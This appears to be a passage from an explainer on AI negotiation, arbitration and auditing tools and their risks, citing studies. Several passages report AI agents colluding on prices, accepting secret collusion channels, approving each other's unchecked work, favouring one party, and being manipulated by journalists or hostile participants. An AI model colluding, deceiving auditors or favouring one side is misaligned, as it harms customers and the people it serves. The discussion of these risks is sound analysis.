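This reply doesn't work when the rule needs a language model every time it is used, as generative social choice does. No short rule explains why GPT-4o predicts that Nadia will rate a plan 2. But people can check the result without understanding the prediction. Twenty residents can show that they would all prefer another statement, and Nadia can correct a rating that the model got wrong. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also develops ways to explain why a group's objections block an option.

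## Can AI agents bargain, judge disputes and check that deals are kept?

A voting rule produces one choice for everybody. But many disputes affect only a few people, who could settle them with a deal if it were easier to bargain and to enforce promises. AI systems could negotiate the terms, judge disagreements about what they mean, and check that each side keeps to them.

AI agents can already strike ordinary deals, but they do less to reduce people's incentives to hide what a deal is worth to them. AI judges and inspectors are not yet good enough for high-stakes disputes.

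### Two delegates and a mediator

Suppose Selim wants to add a floor to a house, which would put Nadia's kitchen in the shade. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a design that would work roughly like this:

1. Each neighbour tells an AI delegate what they want. The delegate reads relevant documents, such as the building plans, and asks about anything important that it is unsure of.
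2. The delegates choose a strategy and talk to a neutral AI mediator, which a trusted third party runs. They can tell it things they would hide from each other, such as Nadia's plan to move away in three years.
3. The mediator searches for terms that both neighbours would like.
4. Each delegate brings back a proposal, explains the trade-offs, and says how hard it would be to get more.
5. The neighbours accept, reject or ask for changes.

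The mediator must not reveal secrets through its proposals. If it suggests that Selim wait exactly three years before building, Selim may guess the confidential reason for the delay.

Forethought says that nobody can yet provide the security AI delegates would need when the stakes are high. Developers also don't know how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests instead of flattering the principal. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

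A delegate also needs to know what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about the employees.

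### When agents trade real things

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), let agents spend real money. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each got $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without asking their owners again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners exchanged the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

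Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, each person's agent was equally likely to be based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of around 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

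People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Perhaps some of them were right, since a slightly worse price for something you want more can still be a better deal. But if people can't tell when their agent is losing them money, they won't know when to replace it.

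Walmart has already deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu also ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and obtained 95.4% of the possible gains, not counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. If delay is costly, the extra rounds could eliminate 21% to 34% of the gains.

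The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before anyone signs would prevent most of these losses.

### Does the stronger model win?

Within one company's family of models, the stronger model usually gets the better deal. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains against a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% against the same seller. Liang and Xu found that strength was a poor guide to bargaining results across companies. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model created plenty of value, but as a seller it kept only 27% when it faced other companies' models.

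Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting. Among the factors the experiment varied, this stated patience explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gains. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for asking prices. These results are compatible because an agent has a real advantage when both sides know it can wait, but may not gain one by sounding tough.

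Training can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that was trained to bargain through rewards for good deals. Its share of the gains from bargaining was more than twice that of much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. A firm that buys a specialised bargaining model could therefore do much better against a household with an ordinary assistant, even if the household's model is more capable overall.

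General-purpose models seem to have room to improve as negotiators. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. The final agreement depended more on opening offers than on what each side valued. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which studied a contest with more than 180,000 negotiations, found that warmth was important to an agent's success. Dominant agents claimed a larger share when they reached a deal, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes.

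People can also exploit agents in ways that have little to do with bargaining. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The employees in Project Deal had no reason to try anything similar with their colleagues' agents. An agent that deals with strangers needs limits it can't override, such as a minimum price that separate software enforces.

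### Could neighbours settle everything themselves?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining took no money, time or effort, people would keep trading until no further deal could benefit everyone involved. Coasean bargaining means settling conflicts through such deals instead of asking an authority to decide. But bargaining among many people usually takes too much time and effort. Suppose a shop's lorry wakes 200 residents every morning, and each would pay 10 euros a week for quiet. A quieter lorry would cost the shop 1,200 euros a week. The residents could cover this with their combined 2,000 euros, but nobody wants to spend months organising them.

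Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine the economic effects of AI agents that search, negotiate and transact on people's behalf. Such agents could do the organising, contacting all 200 residents in a minute. But each resident would still have a reason to claim not to mind the noise and let the others pay.

The result would also depend on what people owned to begin with. Suppose Selim's new floor is worth 20,000 euros to him, and Nadia would want at least 30,000 to put up with the shade. If the law gives Nadia a right to light, Selim won't pay her price, so he doesn't build. If the law lets Selim build, Nadia would have to pay him at least 20,000 euros not to, but she has only 5,000 in savings, so he builds. In both cases there is no further deal to make, but Nadia is much better off in the first. Someone still has to decide who holds the right, and that is the kind of value conflict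 the deal was supposed to avoid.

Easier bargaining may therefore make courts and legislatures more important, because people will trade more of the rights these institutions assign. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and they consider using auctions to allocate resources fairly. An auction treats people fairly only if they have fair budgets. A city might give every resident the same number of credits to spend on, say, parking spaces and garden plots, but it would still have to choose what to auction.

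A deal can also benefit everyone who signs it but harm others, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents colluded in some experiments.

### The gains that bargaining can't reach

Coase's argument assumed costless bargaining, but bargaining has a cost that faster communication doesn't remove. Suppose Ivo owns a garage that Nadia might buy. It is worth v to Nadia and c to Ivo, in units of 100,000 euros. Each knows only their own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

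A sale is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 16,700 euros, counting cases without a sale as zero. Could a mediator achieve this by asking both sides for their figures and arranging a sale whenever v exceeds c?

Nadia would like to understate v to get a lower price. To keep her honest, the mediator has to make her expected gain grow with v, at a rate equal to her chance of buying. Otherwise she would do better by pretending the garage was worth slightly less to her. If all worthwhile sales go ahead, her chance of buying is v, the probability that c is lower than v. Her expected gain must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values of v. By the same reasoning, Ivo must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average of 1/3, but their trades create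 only 1/6, so someone else has to supply the rest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each have private information and neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

Without a subsidy, a mediator does best for Ivo and Nadia by arranging a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Nadia's chance of buying then falls to v − 1/4 (or zero if v is below 1/4), so she needs an average gain of only 9/128 to be honest. Ivo needs the same, and the total of 9/64 is exactly the gain these sales create.

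| Rule | When Ivo sells | Average gain | Share of the maximum | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | v is greater than c | 1/6 | 100% | 1/6 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | about 84% | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 1/8 | 75% | None |

The best rule prevents 44% of worthwhile sales but loses only 16% of the gains, because the sales it prevents are the least valuable. Posting a price of 50,000 euros without any negotiation (last row) captures three quarters of the possible gains. In this example, even a negotiation system that carried out the best rule perfectly would add only about nine percentage points.

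One way to reach the 84% is for both to submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if Nadia's is higher. Let v be the garage's value to Nadia and c its value to Ivo, in units of 100,000 euros. When each expects the other to bid strategically, Nadia does best to bid 2v/3 + 1/12 and Ivo to ask 2c/3 + 1/4. If the garage is worth 80,000 euros to Nadia and 60,000 to Ivo, she bids about 61,700 and he asks 65,000, so they miss a deal that would have gained them a combined 20,000 euros.

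Loyal AI delegates could work out those bids instantly but would still miss the deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that as agents become more capable, their reasons for keeping information private will probably limit what they exchange more than shortages of time or space. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys trading from floor brokers to AI agents and concludes that "impossibility results persist; only their cost moves". In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

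The limit doesn't apply everywhere. Liang and Xu's agents could capture more than 95% of the gains partly because only the buyer had private information about demand. Competition also helps, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. AI agents could add competition by finding Nadia fifty garages instead of one. But only one house is next to her kitchen, so she and Selim can't look for other people to bargain with.

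The same mathematics makes starting rights even more important. If Nadia had owned the garage first, Ivo could have bought it only if he valued it at least 25,000 euros more than she did. So the garage stays with its first owner whenever their values are within 25,000 euros of each other, which happens 44% of the time. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) showed that the most efficient procedure favours the status quo in a broader class of such cases. A court that assigns a right therefore can't assume that bargaining will move it to whoever values it most.

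### Proof, or a fixed price

AI could do more if it could verify private facts. Suppose Nadia wants the garage because she pays 200 euros a month to park elsewhere. An AI system could read her parking contract and confirm the amount to the mediator without showing Ivo the document. The two would miss fewer good deals if they had to guess less about each other. If proof became easy to provide, buyers who place a low value on an item would want to prove it, and sellers would start to treat a lack of proof as a sign that a buyer values the item highly.

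But no contract shows how much Nadia would enjoy having a workshop. The mediator could inspect her delegate's instructions, which might state the highest price she would pay. If Nadia knew this, she would give her delegate a false figure, and it would then serve her less well. A delegate can act faithfully on its principal's wishes only if the principal can safely tell it what they are.

Another approach is to ask negotiators for their secrets after they have made a deal, when the secrets no longer give them a bargaining advantage. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people in the United States, who worked in pairs to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

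A buyer who needs the domain before a product launch will hide the deadline during the negotiation, because a seller who knew about it could demand more money. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. If the seller also wants to finish quickly, they can agree on an early date that neither had dared to suggest.

Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals. The AI mostly added practical terms about payment dates, the transfer of the domain and assurances about its condition. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any terms besides the price. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

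These results look much better than those of older software. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of a system called Inspire, in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Inspire used preferences people had entered before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen talks to improve their deal. A language model can collect people's current preferences and draft the new terms itself.

It is less clear how much the new terms were worth. Yang and Nyarko did not score the deals against what each side stood to gain, and people may accept a harmless clause about paperwork without valuing it much. The comparison group also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. If people came to expect a second stage, they might bargain differently in the first. The method also improves only deals that people have already made, so it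 would not help Ivo and Nadia, whose sealed bids did not produce a deal.

### An arbitrator for fifty euros

Cheap judging can make new deals possible as well as settle old disputes. Suppose Selim promises to finish the building work by June or pay Nadia 2,000 euros. If enforcing the promise would cost her 3,000 euros, Selim can ignore it. If it would cost her 50, he has a good reason to finish on time, and she may never need to enforce anything.

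In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a decision from someone other than a court. In Forethought's design, an AI arbitrator reads the contract before anyone signs it, and the parties confirm its interpretation. If they later disagree, it collects documents and messages, interviews both sides, and simulates a debate between reasonable points of view. It then gives a decision, with reasons and references to earlier cases. If the parties have deposited money with a third party, the system can release it automatically.

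In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering a cautious version of this, an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely through documents. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing the award. Such cases avoid the need to judge conflicting evidence about physical events, which Forethought considers one of the hardest problems. An AI arbitrator can check whether Selim's invoice matches the contract, but it has a harder time deciding whether the builders left a crack in Nadia's wall or someone edited the photograph.

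Evidence that models give sensible advice in disputes isn't enough to show that they judge fairly. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2024 study in which language models chose how to intervene in disputes, and raters judged their choices to be as good as or better than people's. An arbitrator's job is closer to the task in Christian and Mazor's experiment, where GPT-4.1 favoured the user, so an AI arbitrator needs the same blinding and party-swapping test as an AI mediator.

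Forethought also suggests having an AI arbitrator decide the same cases as a human one, with only the human's decision counting. Human arbitrators sometimes disagree with each other, so researchers should give some cases to two people and check whether the AI agrees with a human as often as the two humans agree with each other. They should look separately at cases where one side had no lawyer, because a system could do well on average and still favour whoever writes the better submission.

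In Forethought's design, a party who loses before the AI arbitrator can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, a larger one for human auditors, and eventually go to court. An automated review helps if the first system missed a document. It helps much less if both systems run on the same model and share its mistakes, so the review should at least use a different model. The fees should be refundable if the appeal succeeds. Otherwise Nadia might accept a wrong decision because she can't afford to appeal.

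The last step is less reliable than it sounds, because American courts usually can't set aside an arbitration award just because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. They can do so for reasons such as fraud, clear bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. If the parties want a person to look at the evidence again, they should say so in the contract. These limits matter most when a company writes the contract for millions of customers, who may not realise they have agreed to an AI arbitrator.

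Forethought is unsure how readily courts will enforce decisions by AI systems, and expects people to need a lot of evidence before they trust these systems with anything important. But disputes over 50 euros often have no realistic chance of reaching a judge, so a fairly accurate AI arbitrator could be a big improvement there, even if it weren't accurate enough to decide who keeps a house.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

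The boards in Critch's story about automated companies could agree to keep their safety checks, but each would need to check that its rivals were complying without showing them its own plans. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the same point about governments. Some treaties fail because nobody can verify them, and an AI arms inspector could help if both sides trusted it not to leak what it saw.

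In this design, two companies, A and B, choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether A ran all the required safety tests. The auditor examines A's records and asks for anything that seems missing. It then tells both companies what it concluded, how good its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Finally, the operator deletes A's data.

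Even short answers can reveal a lot. If B can ask any yes-or-no question about A's production costs, 20 questions can pick out one figure from a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The companies therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit follow-ups.

A also controls what the auditor sees. It could delete records, forge them, or build a fake computer system for the auditor to inspect. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real environments from fake ones. Checking more kinds of evidence should help, since it is harder to invent electricity bills, deliveries and staff messages that are all consistent than to forge one report. But A could have capable AI systems to help with the forgery, so the auditor might still be fooled.

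B has a different worry, which is that someone could have changed the agreed auditor to favour A. A needs to know that the machine can't secretly keep or send out its data. More ambitious designs would let both sides verify the hardware and the code it runs, so that neither has to trust the operator. Forethought thinks the really useful versions will be hard to build because they need to be extremely reliable. It guesses that early uses might include checking that a company has withheld only legally protected documents from a lawsuit, or that a product comes from ethical suppliers whose names the seller wants to keep secret.

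Mistakes would do harm even if nobody cheated the auditor. Suppose it inspects 10,000 companies, of which 100 are breaking an agreement. It catches 95% of those and wrongly accuses 2% of the other 9,900. It accuses 95 guilty companies and 198 innocent ones, so about two thirds of its accusations are false. An innocent company could clear its name by showing its records to human inspectors, but it had agreed to the AI auditor to avoid human inspection. The agreement should therefore specify beforehand which people may see the records after an accusation and what they may do with them.

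The public could use similar tools to check on institutions that do not want to be inspected. Forethought cites the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI system with access to the Post Office's internal records might have detected that they contradicted its public claims. The easiest first step is to give such tools to auditors and inspectors who already have a legal right to the records. Forethought suggests first testing the tools on public documents from old scandals, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. The test should also include files from honest organisations, to check whether the system reports fraud where there is none.

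## Could better coordination tools strengthen the wrong groups?

An AI inspector that two rival companies trust could confirm that both have run their safety tests, but it could just as easily confirm that neither has sold below a price they secretly agreed on. Forethought accepts that confidential coordination tools could help with price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, but expects that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm. Whether this is right depends largely on which groups fail to coordinate today, and why.

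### Five bakeries and their customers

Suppose a town has five bakeries and 100,000 customers. If the bakeries agreed to raise prices, each bakery would gain 200,000 euros a year and each customer would lose 12 euros. Customers would lose more in total than the bakeries would gain. But the five owners have a strong reason to meet, while hardly any customer would give up an evening to save 12 euros.

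Better coordination tools don't automatically favour the bakeries, because five people can already talk to each other easily. But they don't trust each other, since each would like the others to charge more while it quietly undercuts them. Customers could benefit more from AI delegates that organise a buying group for them, although some would still free-ride on the others. Tools for large discussions should therefore mostly help the public, while tools for secret verification could help small groups whose members would otherwise cheat each other.

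In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours quotes a similar warning from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin argues that everyone is better off if everyone coordinates, but that a step towards more coordination can do harm if it leaves some people out.

### Catching the cheat

Suppose several bakeries agree to fix prices. A bakery that secretly undercuts the others gains an extra 3,000 euros a week, but loses 4,000 a week once they notice and start a price war. If they notice after one week, a week of price war wipes out the gain. If they notice after half a year, the cheat has made 78,000 euros, and wiping that out takes about 20 weeks. An AI auditor that read every bakery's accounts would catch cheating early enough to make it unprofitable. If the auditor then deleted the data, as Forethought's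 design requires, competition authorities would also have less evidence to find.

AI pricing agents may not need an agreement to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how far above. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a simulated market, instructing "patient" ones to maximise long-term profit.

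| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The third row fits the bakery example, because a seller can't punish cheating it doesn't see. The fourth row shows that a difference in model size offers little protection, since the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

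But high prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Only one of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone punished the cut. Others followed rules of thumb, such as setting prices that changed with the currency unit, which should make no difference. Customers overpay either way, but a regulator can fix a bad rule of thumb by correcting one agent, while stopping a cartel requires acting against the whole group. The agent that punished the cut was GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than some of the others, so the result is only mildly reassuring about newer systems.

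A regulator would also need to know what data each agent receives. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents could keep prices high, even for identical goods, when they set a price every period from the full price history, including their rival's prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only occasionally.

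AI agents may not refuse to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered 12 models a secret communication channel or secret strategic hints during games, and told them that these were unfair to other players. Ten models accepted both at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, but often accepted when the researchers described the same tools neutrally. One of the games was about bluffing, so these results may not predict how agents would behave in real business, but a cartel is unlikely to tell its agents that its channel is unfair. Stopping collusion after it has started may be even harder. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that agents often kept approving each other's unchecked work after their reward for doing so had ended.

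### Finding fellow plotters

Coup plotters take a risk whenever they approach someone. If a plot needs ten officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only about 35%. Forethought describes a matchmaking tool that would learn people's private wishes and introduce those who want compatible things. Such a tool could help plotters find willing officers without first approaching people who might report them. It could also help officers who would refuse an unlawful order find each other. Forethought notes that tyrants have often restricted people's ability to network for this reason.

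Forethought has no firm answer to the resulting privacy problem. If the operator can read everyone's wishes, a government or company could use them for surveillance, but if nobody can read them, criminals can use the tool safely.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes another route, in which senior officials get exclusive access to superhuman AI for planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattacks. They might then need few human accomplices, and restricting coordination tools would do little to stop them.

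### Better agents for those who can pay

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as gaps in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in the agents' quality and number. Forethought expects negotiation, arbitration and facilitation tools to favour wealthy users by default, because running them well may take a lot of computing power.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models get better deals for their owners. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to the weaker Haiku and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than in evenly matched negotiations, or 6,000 euros more on a 300,000-euro flat. But when Liang and Xu increased the amount at stake, GPT-5.2 buyers left more of the gains to the seller than GPT-4o-mini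 buyers did.

A skilled agent can even help the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. When some players let an AI delegate act for them, it proposed better trades, and players who acted without help gained 21.6% more. But everyone in these groups could have used the delegate. A tenant who can't afford one may not benefit when the landlord's agent is told to get the highest possible rent.

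*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The first looks more practical for the tenant, who can't choose a landlord by the quality of the landlord's agent.

### Threats and permanent promises

A tool that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose a property developer threatens to sue any resident who objects to its plans. Each lawsuit would cost it 20,000 euros, so residents doubt that it would follow through. If an AI system will automatically take 50,000 euros from the developer whenever it fails to sue an objector, residents have good reason to believe the threat. If they give in, the developer gets its way without paying for any lawsuits.

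Residents could bind themselves never to give in, but this would work only if they did it first. Forethought warns that commitment tools could lead to such a race to extort. If both sides bind themselves before learning what the other has done, they end up with the lawsuits neither wanted.

A sensible limit would be to allow a binding commitment only if the people it affects agree to it. This would allow Selim's promise to pay Nadia if the building work runs late, which she would accept, and rule out the developer's threat, which no resident would agree to. The limit would have exceptions, since countries sometimes deter attacks with threats that their enemies never accepted. Courts could refuse to enforce extortionate commitments, though automatic payment systems might bypass the courts.

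Forethought also worries that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. The neighbours might agree on a rule for vacant sites that software enforces for a hundred years, with no way out for people not yet born. Expiry dates and rights of withdrawal reduce this danger, but a commitment that is easy to leave gives the other side less assurance. A treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal, which would let a later government change course and give the other members time to respond.

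### Loopholes that are slow to close

Forethought uses the term "charter tech" for AI tools that read a constitution, company charter or set of community rules, predict how people might abuse it, and suggest fixes. Suppose a housing association's charter lets any meeting of ten members sell the shared garden. The tool could warn the association about this rule, or it could help a developer find ten members willing to sell and a time to meet when the others are unlikely to notice.

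Forethought thinks these tools could still be very beneficial if access is wide and their use is transparent. That view is more convincing where flaws can be fixed quickly. A software company can often patch a security flaw within days, but the housing association may have to wait for its annual meeting, and a country may need years to amend its constitution. Developers of charter tools could first report serious loopholes privately to the people who can close them, and publish after a deadline. If those people want to exploit the loophole themselves, a court or opposition party should see the report as well.

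### How good are the replies?

80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are uncommon. It thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a solution that would be less harmful to everyone. Its examples are companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars.

This is probably true of many wars, which leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. It fits the polluter less well, because a company may understand what it is doing and profit from it, as the bakeries would. Such people needn't be malicious to use coordination tools harmfully. Rare malice could also account for a large share of the damage, since one successful coup can do more harm than thousands of failed negotiations. Historians could test the reply by taking a broad sample of disastrous decisions, judging whether the people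 responsible expected to benefit at others' expense, and weighting each case by the harm it did.

Forethought replies that people can also use the tools to coordinate against cartels and coups. The bakery example supports this, because customers have more to gain from easier organisation. But the bakeries could adopt the tools years before customers do, and use their profits to keep the advantage. Researchers could test this in a simulated market by giving tools to nobody, sellers only, both sides at once, or sellers first and customers later. If prices stayed high in the last case, wide access would have come too late.

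Forethought also argues that somebody will build these tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early and shape them. This argument works well for negotiation software, which companies have good reason to sell. It works less well for secret verification, because Forethought expects commercial incentives to be too weak there and wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for it. The tool that would help a cartel most may therefore depend on the support that Forethought recommends. Even if a tool is inevitable, that is a better reason to improve its safeguards than to speed up its development. Investment figures and delays between prototypes and products would show how inevitable each tool is.

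### Choosing safer versions

Forethought calls the tools it favours "defense-favoured". The term means careful projects that choose protective versions and take the possible harms seriously, rather than faster progress on coordination technology in general. Forethought is "not yet confident which the best bits of the space are" and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

The mechanisms above suggest a rough comparison:

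| Tool | Who may gain most | Main danger | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent facilitation | Large groups that struggle to meet | Slanted summaries | Publish the comments and the method |
| Public oversight of institutions | Citizens, auditors and courts | False or politically motivated accusations | Right of reply and human review |
| Private negotiation | People with better agents | Deals at outsiders' expense | Basic agents for everyone |
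| Secret verification | Rivals who fear cheating, including cartels | Stronger cartels and plots | Public notice of who uses it and why |

Facilitation and public oversight look safest because they mainly help large groups. Forethought describes an ambitious form of oversight in which public bodies would continuously deposit their records in a secure system that no person could browse. AI would compare the records with the bodies' public claims and report contradictions without releasing the data. An official could still ruin a rival department by publicising a normal number of mistakes, so departments need a chance to respond before findings are published. A fixed schedule or random draw should also decide which department is examined most closely, so that a president can't aim the system at critics.

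One test for a private deal is whether it could survive if outsiders knew it existed. An arms treaty usually could, even if inspectors kept the details secret, but a price-fixing agreement could not. Operators of verification systems could publish who has hired them and for what general purpose, and store the full record where a court could open it. Dissidents in a dictatorship would need an exception to this disclosure, and criminals would try to use it too.

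In an experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), public rules and logs helped reduce collusion among AI agents that could divide markets between them. Without any controls, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. The rate fell to 5.6% when software compared market results with a public list of violations, imposed penalties and recorded everything in a log that could only be added to. The software checked for a known kind of collusion, so an unfamiliar scheme might have escaped it.

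Logs can also help cartels if they show every seller its rivals' latest prices, because members can then spot cheating more easily. Authorities should get such data immediately, and the public could get it later or in summary.

Broad access matters most where one group could use AI to take power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several stakeholders, checking them for secret loyalties, and buying critical government systems from more than one supplier. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A parliament with much weaker AI than the executive has would struggle to notice what the executive was doing.

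Forethought's arbitration design lets either party appeal to a human, with random audits as a further check. This protects Nadia from an unfair ruling, but it doesn't protect the bakeries' customers, because neither side of a cartel agreement wants to complain. People harmed by a deal should therefore be able to appeal too, even if they never signed it.

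## Which tools are ready, and for which decisions?

A right of appeal limits the damage from an AI tool's mistakes only if people notice them and the office has time to hear their appeals. Before relying on a tool, a council therefore needs to know whether it works well enough for the decision at hand. A system that is good enough to draft a proposal for Nadia and her neighbours may still make too many mistakes to decide whether Selim can build.

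### Five tests

A tool is ready for a decision if it passes five tests at the stakes involved:

1. Reliability: it does the task well every time, including in unusual cases.
2. Comparison: it does better than what the institution would otherwise use, such as a trained mediator or a page limit, given the same time and money.
3. Gaming: it still works when people try to exploit it.
4. Real use: an institution has used it with real consequences.
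5. Acceptance: the people whom the result binds accept it, including those who lose.

A tool can pass some of these tests and fail others. People liked live AI facilitators that did not improve the group's decision. Walmart's use of negotiating agents shows that a large buyer finds them worthwhile, but not that its suppliers are happy with the deals.

### Advice and binding decisions

Suppose an AI mediator drafts 100 agreements between neighbours and two are bad. If the neighbours can reject a draft, each bad one wastes perhaps ten minutes. If drafts take effect automatically, somebody may lose the light in their kitchen. The error rate is the same, but in the first case people who know the facts check every draft before it takes effect.

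People also have more reason to mislead a tool when its result is binding, so trials with nothing at stake can't show that it resists gaming. Tessler and colleagues warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people may learn to manipulate a mediator by using it repeatedly, even without understanding how it works, so a single session can't show this either. They treat the mediator's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject, and say researchers still need to find out what strategic behaviour to expect.

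*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* gives some early evidence that one hostile participant can often change which side an AI-written group statement takes, especially when opinion is evenly split and the group most needs a fair mediator. On one small model, a set of defences cut the rate of such changes from 57.9% to 20.2%, but also changed about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking. The study tested only lightweight models, and leading ones may do better.

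Advice can also become binding without anyone deciding that it should. An official who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations needs about a year of full-time work to review them. At 30 seconds each, the review takes about two weeks, and the official will probably approve nearly everything. The design in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* requires a person to explicitly endorse the final result and keeps a log of the procedure. This is a sensible minimum, but a recorded endorsement doesn't show that the person considered the case. An office could add known mistakes to the queue and count how many its staff catch. If they catch few, the tool is in effect making the decisions and should meet the higher standard.

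### What a 2% error rate can hide

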